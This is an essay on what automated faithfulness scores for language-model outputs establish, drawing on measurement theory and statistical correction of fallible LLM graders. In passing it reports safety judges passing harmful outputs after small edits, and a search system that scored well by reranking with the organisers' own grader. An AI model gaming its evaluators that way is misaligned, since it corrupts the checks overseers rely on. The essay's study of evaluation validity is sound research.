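# Does automated evaluation verify AI outputs, or only measure them against a chosen proxy?

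## What a faithfulness score measures and how it is computed

Automated evaluation uses one computer program to grade the output of another. Developers use it with large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to check text that must be based on particular documents, such as a summary of a hospital stay or an answer drawn from a company's files. The grading program compares the text with the documents and returns a percentage, and companies publish these scores. One vendor's comparison, SupportLogic's *Hallucination and Quality Control for GenAI Summarization* (2026), gives Gemini 1.5 Pro a faithfulness score of 94.1% and GPT-4o Mini 73.6%.

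A buyer could read a faithfulness score of 94.1% as the share of the text that is true, as a measure of the system's honesty, or only as how often a second program accepted what the first one wrote. The difference matters to a doctor who signs the summary or a bank that sends it to a client.

People can do the checking themselves, but this is too slow and expensive for routine output, so a program does the grading. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) had 25 clinicians check 13,290 statements from the hospital-course summaries of 100 patients, with three clinicians checking each statement. This took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per verdict. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid about $4 for a human check of one short biography and estimated that checking 6,500 would cost $26,000.

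### The computation

The usual procedure took shape in 2023 in FActScore and *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023), an open-source toolkit for testing systems that look up documents before they answer. The procedure has four steps.

The program first splits the text into claims. Es and colleagues give a language model the answer and ask it to "create one or more statements from each sentence". Whole sentences are too coarse a unit because one sentence can contain several claims, some supported and some not. Min and colleagues found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, and that a biography of 110 to 150 words contained between 26 and 41 separate claims. When Chung and colleagues split doctors' own summaries at the full stops, 19.8% of the pieces made no checkable claim because they were fragments, questions or orders. Having a language model rewrite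 the text as simple claims reduced that to 0.4%, but the grader then judges a paraphrase of what the doctor wrote.

Next the program finds the passages relevant to each claim. Ragas uses the passages the system had looked up to write its answer. Chung and colleagues break the patient's whole record into small statements, store them in a searchable index, and pull out the closest matches for each claim. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a public ranking run by Google, skips the search and gives the grader the entire document, up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments) long. A search can miss the relevant passage, and a well-supported claim then looks unsupported.

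Each claim then gets a verdict, which in Ragas is either yes or no. Chung and colleagues use three labels: supported, not supported, and not addressed by the record. *WINSYN* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research test built on simulated company email, adds a "partially supported" label worth half a point.

The last step is a division. If S is the set of claims and V the set of claims that the grader marked as supported, the faithfulness score is

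F = |V| / |S|

Chung and colleagues print a sample score sheet for a 77-year-old man with an infection of the bile ducts. The AI-written summary contained 30 claims and the grader accepted 27, for a score of 90%. It rejected two. One gave worsening septic shock as the reason for the patient's breathing tube, but the nurses' notes gave a procedure. The other mentioned a history of cardiomyopathy that the grader did not find in the retrieved notes. Those notes neither supported nor contradicted the remaining claim, that he arrived vomiting.

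The simple formula assumes that every claim has equal weight, that the sources do not contradict one another, and that whether a source supports a claim is beyond dispute. Equal weight means that a wrong drug dose lowers the score no more than a wrong date of admission. Min and colleagues state all three assumptions openly, and chose biographies checked against Wikipedia because they roughly hold there. These assumptions hold less well in a patient's record, which dozens of authors write over several days.

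The score also doesn't account for what the text leaves out. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy and gets the faithful but useless reply that it is renewable and clean "but it has some challenges too". They therefore run a second check for responses that evade the request, and this check lowered models' final scores by 1% to 5%. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) concede in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that a system could avoid all unsupported claims by copying the source.

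### Two kinds of grader

The grader is the program that gives the verdicts. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists two ways to get verdicts for the faithfulness formula: checking each claim directly against the context, or using a specialised classifier. A general language model with written instructions, often called an LLM judge, usually does the direct check.

A trained classifier is a fairly small model that has learned from labelled examples to estimate whether one passage implies another. *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (Jing, Billa and Godbout, 2024) tested one such classifier, Vectara's HHEM, on travel-industry text. HHEM takes a source and a claim and returns a number between 0 and 1, without an explanation. Because it can process only 512 tokens at a time, Jing and colleagues slid a window along the source, scored the claim against each stretch and kept the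 highest score. A claim that depends on two distant passages may therefore never be scored against both at once.

An instructed language model reads the source, the text and a set of rules, then writes a verdict, usually with an explanation. It can handle longer documents and looser wording, but the rules must be written carefully. Jing and colleagues asked models for scores from 1 to 5, and GPT-4 did best overall. It still gave the lowest score to 6.8% of 1,393 faithful sentences, mainly because it treated a single sentence's failure to cover everything in the source as unfaithfulness rather than incompleteness.

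Testing a grader takes cases where somebody has already settled the answer. The verdict that counts as correct in such a test is the reference label, usually a human expert's, and a sample that carries both reference labels and grader verdicts is a calibration set. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the two coincide. Two further figures separate the grader's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of truly supported claims that it accepts, and specificity is the share of truly unsupported claims that it rejects. (Some papers, Tamber and colleagues' among them, count a caught error as the positive case and so use the two words the other way round.)

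The agreement rate alone can hide a grader that barely works. Jacovi and colleagues tried GPT-4o as a grader with several sets of instructions on about 400 responses that people had already labelled. These are the results for two of them, with whole responses as the unit:

| Instructions to GPT-4o | Agreement rate | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give one overall verdict | 84.7% | 98.8% | 6.5% |
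| Label every sentence and quote the evidence | 80.5% | 82.9% | 67.7% |

The first grader agreed with people more often than the second but caught almost none of the bad responses. Because most responses were good, a program that accepted all of them would have agreed with people about as often. Suppose the same error rates applied to individual claims, and the sources supported 900 out of 1,000. The first grader would accept about 890 of the supported claims and 94 of the 100 unsupported ones, for a score of 98%. The second grader's score would be 78%, even though the text, its true faithfulness of 90%, and the underlying model are the same. An analyst can use a calibration set to correct for such errors, within limits that statistical theory specifies.

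The problem persists with newer models. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 as a grader on 320 labelled responses, and its figures imply a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 68%.

### Grounding and correctness

Even a grader that made no mistakes would measure only whether a text is faithful, meaning that a given set of source documents supports all its claims, even if those documents are wrong. A claim is factually accurate if it matches the world. Honesty means saying what one believes and not trying to create a false belief, so a witness who sincerely misremembers is honest but inaccurate.

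Published grading instructions explicitly distinguish support in the source from factual correctness. Sutradhar and colleagues end their grader's rules with the sentence "Faithfulness measures grounding in retrieved evidence, not factual correctness against the reference." Jacovi and colleagues tell their grader not to use world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial". In their example, the source describes apples as red and bananas as yellow, and the response adds that bananas are cheaper than apples. The correct label for that claim is "unsupported", whatever the actual prices, because the source doesn't mention them.

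Sutradhar and colleagues scored the same answers on several scales, including faithfulness to the retrieved emails, soundness and completeness. Soundness drops when a claim contradicts a reference answer fixed before the emails were written. Across four datasets and two systems, faithfulness ranged from 0.88 to 0.93, soundness from 0.75 to 0.88, and completeness from 0.41 to 0.67. A language model gave all of these scores, so none of them directly establishes whether an answer is true. Still, the gap between faithfulness and soundness is what one would expect from an archive of workplace email. When a decision changes, the old message stays in the archive, and an answer based on that message is faithful to its source but wrong.

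Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, used five language models and a trained classifier to check summaries of cancer research. The five models gave AI-written scientific summaries a score of 88.9% and human-written lay summaries a score of 61.6%. Stenzl and colleagues attribute the gap largely to background that the human authors added for lay readers, and note that a statement can be "factually correct but still unfaithful". The comparison is loose because the two groups of summaries covered different papers for different audiences, and the graders saw only each paper's title and abstract. The lower score therefore doesn't show that the human authors got two-fifths of their facts wrong.

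Strict grounding can also penalise caution. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small pilot from November 2026, Ragas gave less than full marks to all twenty responses tested, including five that the author had judged free of unsupported claims. Ragas marked responses down for the sentence "I don't have that information" because the source did not contain it. The author does not call this a flaw in Ragas, which measures whether a response stays within its context. The paper concludes that such metrics do not suit tasks where withholding an answer is the right behaviour.

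Benchmark designers already treat grounding and factual recall as separate properties. Cheng and colleagues have one test for grounding and another for factual questions that a model must answer from memory. *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, from Hacks/Hackers, reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored almost the same on grounding (69.6% and 69.0%) but about twenty points apart on memory (55.8% and 76.4%). Some of the gap on memory comes from GPT-5 declining to answer more often, which is not much of a fault.

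Es and colleagues acknowledged from the start that their metrics were "proxies for correctness". A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of the one that matters because it is easier to obtain. In measurement theory, a measurement's construct validity is how well it captures the property it is named after. The name "faithfulness" is also ambiguous, because researchers call an explanation faithful when it reflects a model's real reasons for an output. The OECD catalogue entry switches from one meaning to the other on the same page.

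### A discharge summary with ten claims

Hospitals have begun to use language models to write discharge summaries, which tell the next doctor what happened during a patient's stay. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital compared 292 pairs of summaries, one by a physician and one by AI, without knowing which was which. Both reviewers of a pair trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI summary in 85.3%.

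Suppose an AI-written summary makes ten claims. Eight are true and supported by the record. The ninth is that the patient takes 15 mg of methotrexate, an arthritis drug, per day. This repeats an error in the record, because the patient takes 15 mg per week. The tenth is that the patient has never smoked, which is true but not in the record.

| Claim | Supported by the record | True |
|---|---|---|
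| 1 to 8 | Yes | Yes |
| 9: methotrexate 15 mg a day | Yes | No |
| 10: never smoked | No | Yes |
| Total | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Faithfulness and factual accuracy are both 90%, but the two measures classify two of the ten claims differently, and the faithfulness score counts the claim that could kill the patient as a success. In general, if a share F of the claims is supported and a share A is true, the share that is both lies between F + A − 1 and the smaller of F and A. When both are 90%, that is between 80% and 90%. Faithfulness alone doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because the whole record could be wrong. Chung and colleagues deal with this by assuming that statements in the record are "known truths" about the patient.

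If the system had written "a week" instead, the summary would have been entirely accurate, and its faithfulness score would have fallen to 80%.

The tenth claim shows why hospitals want the score anyway. The system had no evidence about smoking and happened to be right, but it may be wrong about the next patient. *Quality, readability, and information fidelity*, a comparison of AI-written and physician-written consent documents, identifies the main risk in the AI versions as medically plausible inferences presented as established facts about the patient. A faithfulness check rejects the smoking claim even though an accuracy check would pass it, and rejecting it is right for a legal or medical document.

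Neither figure shows whether the system detected the wrong dose. Doctors prescribe methotrexate for arthritis weekly, and a model trained on medical text may well contain that information. It could have detected the error and copied it anyway, or copied it without detecting it. The ten claims and both percentages would be the same in either case. Distinguishing the two cases requires experiments that separately establish what the model represents as true.

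### From claims to documents

A published percentage describes a population of claims, while a reader usually has one document in hand. If a share p of claims is supported and a document makes n independent claims, the chance that it contains at least one unsupported claim is

1 − pⁿ

For p = 0.98 and n = 20 this comes to 33%, so a system that is "98% faithful" would put at least one unsupported claim into about a third of its twenty-claim documents. At 30 claims, the length of Chung and colleagues' sample summary, the figure is 45%. To keep 95% of twenty-claim documents free of unsupported claims, the system would need to be 99.7% faithful.

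Errors in real documents are not independent. Min and colleagues found that they became more frequent towards the end of a text, partly because one mistake leads to others. This clustering puts more errors into fewer documents. A claim-level score of 98% is compatible with errors in anywhere from 2% to 40% of documents. The figure is 2% if every claim in the affected documents is wrong, and 40% if no document has more than one error. A vendor informing a hospital should therefore publish the document rate as well. Jacovi and colleagues in effect do so, since they fail a whole response for a single ungrounded claim. This is one reason scores on their ranking look low beside vendors' claim-level figures, and the two should not be compared directly.

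An average score also doesn't show which documents are bad. ChatGPT scored 58% overall in Min and colleagues' test, but its score fell from 80% for well-known people to 16% for obscure ones. *A sentence level assessment framework for evaluating AI generated study summaries* (2026), a conference abstract on AI summaries of clinical studies, describes inaccuracies and omissions as "often masked by high aggregate performance scores". Strictly, verification means establishing, by a procedure others can repeat, that a particular output has a stated property. Chung and colleagues' claim-by-claim sheet comes much closer to that than the percentage at the top of it, because a clinician can compare the sentence about the breathing tube with the nurses' notes and see whether the grader was right.

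Defenders of automated grading hold that a faithfulness score verifies a useful property, at a scale no human staff could match, if the grader's error rates are known and people have good reason to trust the sources. Critics hold that the score measures only how often one program classifies another's statements as supported by some documents, and that truth and honesty need separate evidence.

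## Arguments from the theory of measurement

Psychologists and physicists argued over what a measurement establishes long before anyone used a program to grade text. Their arguments apply to faithfulness scores with few changes, and some of them support each side of the debate.

### Checking against a standard

Every check compares something with a standard. A laboratory that measures sodium in blood tests its analyser on samples of known concentration, which the supplier has compared with a better standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes a chain of such comparisons that runs back to primary measurement standards. A financial auditor judges a company's accounts against accounting rules, and people still value the audit even though the rules could have been different. A faithfulness grader judges an AI output against source documents. If relying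 on a chosen standard meant that the grader could not verify anything, the same would be true of auditors and laboratories.

Faithfulness is also unusually easy to inspect because it is a relation between two texts, and anyone with access can read both. A psychologist, by contrast, cannot observe a patient's anxiety directly. If a summary reports that a patient arrived with a fever, and the grader quotes a line of the admission note recording it, a reader can confirm the verdict without trusting the grader or knowing how it works.

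The argument from quotation is good, within limits. A quotation can show that a claim has support but not that support is missing, so a reader who wants to confirm an "unsupported" verdict has to search the whole record. An accurate quotation can also mislead if a later note corrects it. Still, accepting an unsupported claim is the more dangerous mistake, and a reader can often catch it by looking up the quotation. The argument therefore supports verdicts that come with their evidence, but not a percentage reported without it.

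The comparison with audits proves less, because auditors do more than compare the annual report with the company's ledger. The ledger may be wrong or incomplete, so they also count the stock in the warehouse and ask the bank to confirm the balance. A faithfulness grader only compares the AI's output with the record it was given. It can verify that the record supports a claim, which is worth knowing, but it doesn't check the record itself against outside evidence.

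The encyclopedia entry also distinguishes an instrument's reading from a measurement outcome. A reading describes the instrument, while an outcome is a claim about the object being measured, usually with a statement of uncertainty. For example, "The grader accepted 27 of 30 claims" is a reading. Turning it into an outcome, such as "The record supports about 90% of the claims, give or take five points," requires knowing how the grader errs.

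### Agreement and the regress of graders

Developers usually show that a grader works by comparing its judgments with people's. Pita (2026) argues in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* that such agreement shows the grader codes reliably but doesn't establish what it is coding. In one of his examples, McCoy and colleagues trained language models to judge whether one sentence implies another, which is also what a trained faithfulness classifier does. They then tested the models on cases where it would be wrong to infer that one sentence implies another because they share most of their words. The models scored below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing and 97% for expert annotators. They had been relying on shared words, and ordinary test sentences had not revealed it. These models were small by current standards, but the problem lies in the test, because routine cases cannot distinguish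 a grader that checks whether a source supports a claim from one that checks word overlap.

People can make the same mistakes as a model. Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT and human raters judge romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates. The ratings correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but with whether the couple had exchanged contact details at only about 0.12. Both the model and the people took negative wording as a sign of rejection, but in these transcripts it weakly predicted attraction. Pita notes that this was a single study of prediction. A hurried reviewer and an automated grader could similarly both accept a fluent sentence that gives the right drug but the wrong dose.

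Pita's objection holds, but agreement can still be evidence that the grader is checking whether claims are supported, provided the test cases are chosen so that shortcuts give the wrong answer. A high agreement rate on routine summaries is much weaker evidence.

If human labels can be wrong, someone has to check them, and that person's checks can be wrong too. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, which critiques four assumptions behind the use of language models as judges: that they can stand in for human judgement, are capable evaluators, scale, and save money.

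Chehbouni and colleagues' best evidence concerns the first assumption. Researchers often validate language-model judges on SummEval, a collection of summaries that people rated for qualities such as fluency. The original annotators compared five summaries at a time on a scale from 1 to 5. Of three later papers that tested language models against those ratings, one gave its model the original definition of fluency but added an irrelevant remark about speech, another wrote its own definition, and the third gave none. The three papers used scales of 1 to 3, 1 to 10 and 1 to 100. A correlation between the human ratings and a model's ratings may be real, but it is hard to say what the two sets have in common.

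Chehbouni and colleagues question judges' capability, citing findings that models apply their own reading of a criterion instead of the one in their instructions, and that safety judges rated up to 100% of harmful outputs as harmless after small changes to the outputs. They also point out that researchers have rated judges' explanations for coherence without testing whether the explanations reflect how the judge reached its verdict. A plausible explanation gives a judge only face validity, meaning that its results look right. This criticism of explanations does not apply to quotations, because whether a quoted line supports a claim does not depend on why the grader chose it.

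The objection to scale is that developers now use the same models to generate training data, train systems and grade them, and judges tend to favour text from their own model family. The paper concedes that automated grading is usually cheaper, but objects that this comparison leaves out harm to displaced workers, the environment and the people whom a biased judge disadvantages. Price and speed determine how many verdicts a hospital can obtain, but do not affect whether the verdicts are right. Much of the paper's evidence comes from models that developers have since replaced, so its failure rates may be out of date, though the doubt about human labels does not depend on the model.

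### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the same regress. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* for testers who had no trustworthy criterion to compare their tests with. A firm can check whether a test predicts sales by looking at the sales. A psychologist measuring rigidity might compare the test with a psychiatrist's ratings, but the psychiatrist may have called a patient rigid because he straightened a desk blotter, and such a rating is no better a standard than the test. Cronbach and Meehl, quoting an earlier author, say that a psychologist who insists on validating each criterion against a more ultimate one faces "infinite frustration".

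They proposed testing a set of predictions instead of looking for a final criterion. A construct is an attribute that nobody observes directly, such as anxiety. A theory links it to other attributes and to observable things, and they called these links a nomological network. In their example, test X correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for predicting sweating, but not for claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety. To support that claim, X should also correlate with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness (0.45 in the example) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68). It should not correlate with social class or career plans, because that would suggest that X measures ambition. If the predictions hold, the researcher may keep the interpretation, although a construct "is at best adopted, never demonstrated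 to be 'correct.'"

In a similar network for faithfulness, the score should fall when a tester deletes the passage that supports a claim, and stay the same when the tester rewords the claim without changing its meaning. It should not rise because the text is longer or more confident. It should not depend on whether a claim is true in the world if the source doesn't address it. Passing all of these tests would justify calling the score "faithfulness" better than only matching some labels would.

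Few developers do this much. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) reviewed benchmarks, or standard tests of language models. The researchers started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences up to 2024, narrowed them to 522 using keywords and a language model, and had 29 expert reviewers choose the final 445. Of these articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers classed 47.8% of the definitions as contested. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Language models did at least part of the scoring in 17.1%.

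These figures cover tests of language models in general, of which faithfulness graders are a small part. The review also relies on judgement, and when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement beyond chance was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect). The review still shows that readers cannot assume anyone has checked what a published benchmark measures.

### The operationalist reply

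One way to stop the regress is to deny that a measurement refers to anything beyond the procedure that produces it. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, wrote in 1927 that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts that Bridgman produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, at which every existing gauge broke down, so he had to decide what "pressure" meant at those levels. He concluded that length measured with a ruler and length measured by timing a beam of light are strictly two concepts, though scientists may use one name for both as long as the two methods agree wherever both apply.

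An operationalist would say that "faithfulness" means whatever a particular grader, with particular instructions, computes, so there is no further question of whether the grader really measures faithfulness. The philosopher Donald Gillies objected that this view automatically makes every method of measurement valid, including bad ones. The view also rules out the claim a vendor wants to make. A hospital cares about a score of 98% because it takes "faithful" to mean that the record supports the text. If the word means only that the procedure returned 98%, the hospital hasn't learned whether the record supports its summaries.

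By Bridgman's condition for sharing a name, the two GPT-4o graders that would score the same text at 98% and 78% measure different quantities, which need different names. Operationalism fails as a defence of faithfulness scores, but it gives a sound reason to publish the grader, its version and its instructions beside every score.

### How thermometers earned trust

The philosopher Hasok Chang studied a case in which scientists got past the regress. Showing that a thermometer is accurate seems to require comparing it with the true temperature, which nobody could know without a thermometer. This was a practical problem because instruments disagreed. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on Chang's book of that name, reproduces his comparison of mercury, alcohol and water thermometers. All three read 0°C in freezing water and 100°C in boiling water, because their makers had marked the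 scales at those two points. When the mercury thermometer read 50°C, the alcohol thermometer read 44°C and the water thermometer read 26°C.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to determine which thermometer fluid was most accurate by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water. He expected the mixture to end up halfway between the two temperatures, at 40 on his 80-degree scale. Mercury came closest at 38.6, while alcohol read 33.7 and water 19.2. But De Luc had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming. John Dalton rejected that assumption, and nobody could test it without a trustworthy thermometer.

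Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers in a way that needed almost no theory. A real property has only one value in a given situation, so thermometers of the same type must at least agree. Mercury thermometers failed this test because their readings depended on the glass: when an air thermometer read 350°C, mercury thermometers made with two kinds of glass read 360.5°C and 354.0°C. Regnault also filled two air thermometers with air at different densities, and these passed, staying within 0.3°C of each other up to about 340°C.

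Regnault's test can show that an instrument is bad, but passing it doesn't prove that the instrument is right. If several types had passed and still disagreed with one another, the test would not have shown which to choose. Agreement between unrelated methods gave further support. In the 1830s, Claude Pouillet measured extreme cold using the expansion of air, the expansion of alcohol and the electric current from a heated junction of two metals, and got consistent results. NYU quotes Chang's phrase for this agreement, a "consistent ring of measurement methods".

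*Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013) summarises Chang's conclusion that scientists improved the concept of temperature and the instruments for measuring it in turn, with each round correcting the last. The process was circular, but the fit between theory and instruments improved each time. Cronbach and Meehl had used the same example, pointing out that people first trusted thermometers because they roughly matched the sense of touch, and later trusted them over touch.

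### Could graders earn trust the same way?

In principle they could, so the regress does not show that no grader can ever be validated. If it did, it would rule out thermometers too. It is still a reason to require the kind of work that Regnault and Pouillet did, and graders do not yet meet that standard.

Regnault's test of whether a thermometer's readings depend on its glass also applies to automated evaluation. Researchers can change something that should make no difference, such as the wording of the instructions, and check whether the results stay the same. They often do not. In one case that Pita reports, researchers asked a language model to find appeals to authority in a fixed set of texts. It first marked them 96% more often than people did. After the researchers added worked examples to the instructions, it marked them 38% less often.

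De Luc's mixtures apply even better to automated evaluation. A tester can take 50 claims that a document plainly supports, add 50 with planted errors, and see whether the grader rates 50% of them as supported. Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, recommend tests like this, which they call controlled degradations. The tester makes an output worse in a known way and checks that the score responds. At Microsoft they have removed sources from a chatbot's answers to test measures of grounding. The method doesn't need a perfect judge, because the tester knows which version is worse. It can also show how large a flaw must be before the score changes.

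Like De Luc's method, planting errors requires an assumption, in this case that planted errors are about as hard to spot as natural ones. A swapped date is easier to plant and to catch than a plausible inference that the notes almost support. Graders may well agree on verbatim copies and flat contradictions, just as every thermometer gave the same reading at 0 and 100, but disagree on the cases in between, which account for most of the disputes about a real summary.

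Pouillet's ring is the hardest part to reproduce. Air, alcohol and an electric current respond to heat for different physical reasons, so a shared error was unlikely, but two language models have learned from much of the same text and may make the same mistakes. At the extreme, the grader and the system are the same program. Clarke and Dietz, whom Thomas and colleagues cite, entered a 2024 search competition with a system that reordered its results using the organisers' own grading tool, and it scored well. Agreement between a language model, a careful reader with the whole record and an exact check of names and numbers would be much stronger evidence than agreement among three language models.

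Benchmarks named for the same concept can disagree, much as thermometers did before Regnault. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and tested whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models in the same order. For safety concepts, the correlations were often weak. Benchmarks for different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often correlated as strongly as benchmarks for the same ability, and some benchmarks resembled each other more because of a shared format than a shared subject. One popular test of social bias correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests.

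A weak correlation between two benchmarks does not show which one, if either, is flawed. Desai and colleagues point out that two sound benchmarks may define the same word differently, and that the field has few if any validated benchmarks to compare the rest with. Their findings also may not apply to faithfulness graders, because their study ranks models, while a faithfulness grader judges claims.

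Tal doubts that the approach from thermometry works for constructs such as well-being, because what should count as well-being is partly an ethical question. Faithfulness is a more promising candidate, since whether a note records a dose of 15 mg does not depend on anyone's values. But testing cannot determine how much inference from the notes a summary may contain. A hospital has to set that rule before it can say whether the grader follows it.

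### Splitting "supported" into parts

Pita's own remedy, which he calls grain calibration, is to make the rule explicit. The researcher divides a construct into the components that its theory requires and turns each component into yes-or-no questions that a language model can answer from the text. The model answers each question separately and quotes the words that justify its answer. A stated formula then combines the answers into a verdict. If the formula puts almost all its weight on one question and none on another that is essential under the theory, the researcher revises the questions and tries again.

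Pita developed the method for social-science concepts such as moral care, but it suits faithfulness well. For the claim "the patient takes 15 mg of methotrexate a week", the questions might be whether the record names the drug, gives that dose, gives that frequency, refers to this patient, and contains no later correction. The claim would pass only if all five answers were yes. When the grader makes a mistake, a reviewer can see which question it got wrong, such as the one about frequency, instead of guessing at the reason for a single verdict. GPT-4o also got better at rejecting bad responses when Jacovi and colleagues told it to label each sentence and quote evidence, which suggests that dividing up the judgment helps, though those instructions changed several things at once.

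The proposal does not escape the regress entirely. Pita fits the weights in the formula to human verdicts, so the formula can reproduce a mistake that people and the model share. He acknowledges that an open procedure may still be the wrong one, and that a mistaken theory produces an instrument that faithfully measures the wrong thing. His June 2026 paper describes the method and leaves the full demonstration to a later one. *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* (2026), which uses Portugal's AMALIA model, adds that such validation does not establish that scores predict outcomes or carry over to other populations and styles of writing. A hospital that validated its grader on discharge summaries, for example, would have to validate it again for consent forms.

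### Why honesty is out of reach

How much a validated grader could establish depends partly on what validity is. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts. Cronbach and Meehl's account defines a construct by its place in a network. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane tied validity to use, counting a score as valid for a purpose if evidence supports the conclusions people draw from it. Denny Borsboom's causal account is the most demanding, since it requires the attribute to exist and differences in it to cause differences in the score.

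Freiesleben prefers the network account for abilities such as reasoning. He finds it unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, and he thinks the account based on use says too little about what a test measures. His reasons apply less to faithfulness, which is a relation between a text and its sources and requires no theory of the model's mind. A tester can delete a supporting passage and check whether the score falls, so a faithfulness test could meet even Borsboom's standard. Messick and Kane's account also matters when people use a score to make decisions outside the laboratory. The same score might justify choosing one vendor over another but be far too weak to justify signing a summary without reading it.

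Honesty is different, and here the critics' argument is close to a proof. A grader computes its score from the source documents D and the text T:

F = f(D, T)

As with the copied methotrexate dose, a system that detected an error and one that missed it can write the same text from the same documents. D and T are then identical, so F is too, however good the grader is. By Borsboom's standard, the score cannot measure honesty, because a change in the system's beliefs cannot affect the score if the text stays the same. On the network account, honest systems might turn out to score higher on average, but a dishonest system would still score well if it were careful and had good sources, and an honest one that made many mistakes would score badly. A claim about honesty needs separate predictions, for example that a system's statements stay the same when a false one would earn it a better result.

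## What can be proved about scores from a fallible grader

A grader that makes mistakes can still yield an accurate score if evaluators know how often it makes each kind of mistake. Statisticians worked this out decades ago for medical screening tests, which also produce false positives and false negatives. Several groups have recently extended the mathematics to language models that grade other models. Their theorems show how to correct a score and what no amount of automated grading can establish.

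In these theorems, "true" means matching human judgment. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, define the true rate as the share of outputs that people would judge correct, and assume that those people agree or have a rule for settling disputes. For faithfulness, the true rate is the share of claims that human labellers would mark as supported by the sources. Real labellers disagree and sources can be wrong, and the methods below correct for neither problem.

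### Correcting a raw score

Let θ be the true rate, s the grader's sensitivity and t its specificity. The grader accepts a share s of the supported claims and wrongly accepts a share 1 − t of the unsupported ones, so its expected raw score is

p = sθ + (1 − t)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model graders.

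Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.98 accepts 92% of a system's claims. The true rate then depends on the specificity:

| Specificity | Calculation | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.32 / 0.38 | 84.2% |
| 0.6 | 0.52 / 0.58 | 89.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.72 / 0.78 | 92.3% |

A published score of 92% could therefore mean that one claim in thirteen is unsupported, or that one in six is. The last row shows that a raw score can also be too low. Lee and colleagues show that the raw score is too high when the true rate is below (1 − t)/(2 − s − t) and too low when it is above. For the grader in the middle row, the crossover is 95.2%, so that grader overrates every system whose true rate is lower than that.

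The denominator, s + t − 1, is called Youden's J in medical testing. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that the difference a grader shows between two systems is the true difference multiplied by J. If two systems' true rates are ten points apart, the grader in the middle row (J = 0.58) shows a gap of 5.8 points. GPT-4o had a J of only 0.053 with the weaker of the two sets of instructions that Jacovi and colleagues tried, so it would show a gap of about half a point.

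The correction reverses this shrinkage by dividing by J, which also magnifies any error in the raw score. For that version of GPT-4o, a one-point change in the raw score would move the corrected score by 19 points.

Collot and colleagues therefore advise developers to choose graders by the average of sensitivity and specificity instead of the agreement rate. In one of their examples, 8.3% of 1,000 responses broke a safety rule. One grader caught 76% of the violations and passed 85% of the acceptable responses, while another caught 57% and passed 92%. The second had the higher agreement rate, at 90% against 85%, because most responses were acceptable. But it was worse at telling systems apart because its J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was lower, at 0.49 against 0.61.

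### How many labels the correction needs

A developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set. Suppose people label 300 randomly chosen claims and find that 10% are unsupported. That leaves 270 claims for estimating sensitivity but only 30 for specificity. If the grader rejects 18 of the 30, the estimated specificity is 0.6, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.42 to 0.78. With the raw score of 92%, the ends of that interval give true rates of 85% and 92%. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus five percentage points would take about 370 unsupported claims, which means labeling about 3,700 randomly chosen claims.

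Lee and colleagues give a formula for the overall uncertainty. If the grader judges n claims, and the calibration set has m₁ supported and m₀ unsupported claims, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² t(1 − t)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s + t − 1)²

Running the grader on more claims reduces only the first term. In the example, with 10,000 graded claims, the corrected score is 89.7%, give or take 4.2 points. The estimate would be more precise, with a margin of 3.4 points, if the developer ignored the grader and reported the share of the 300 labelled claims that people had accepted.

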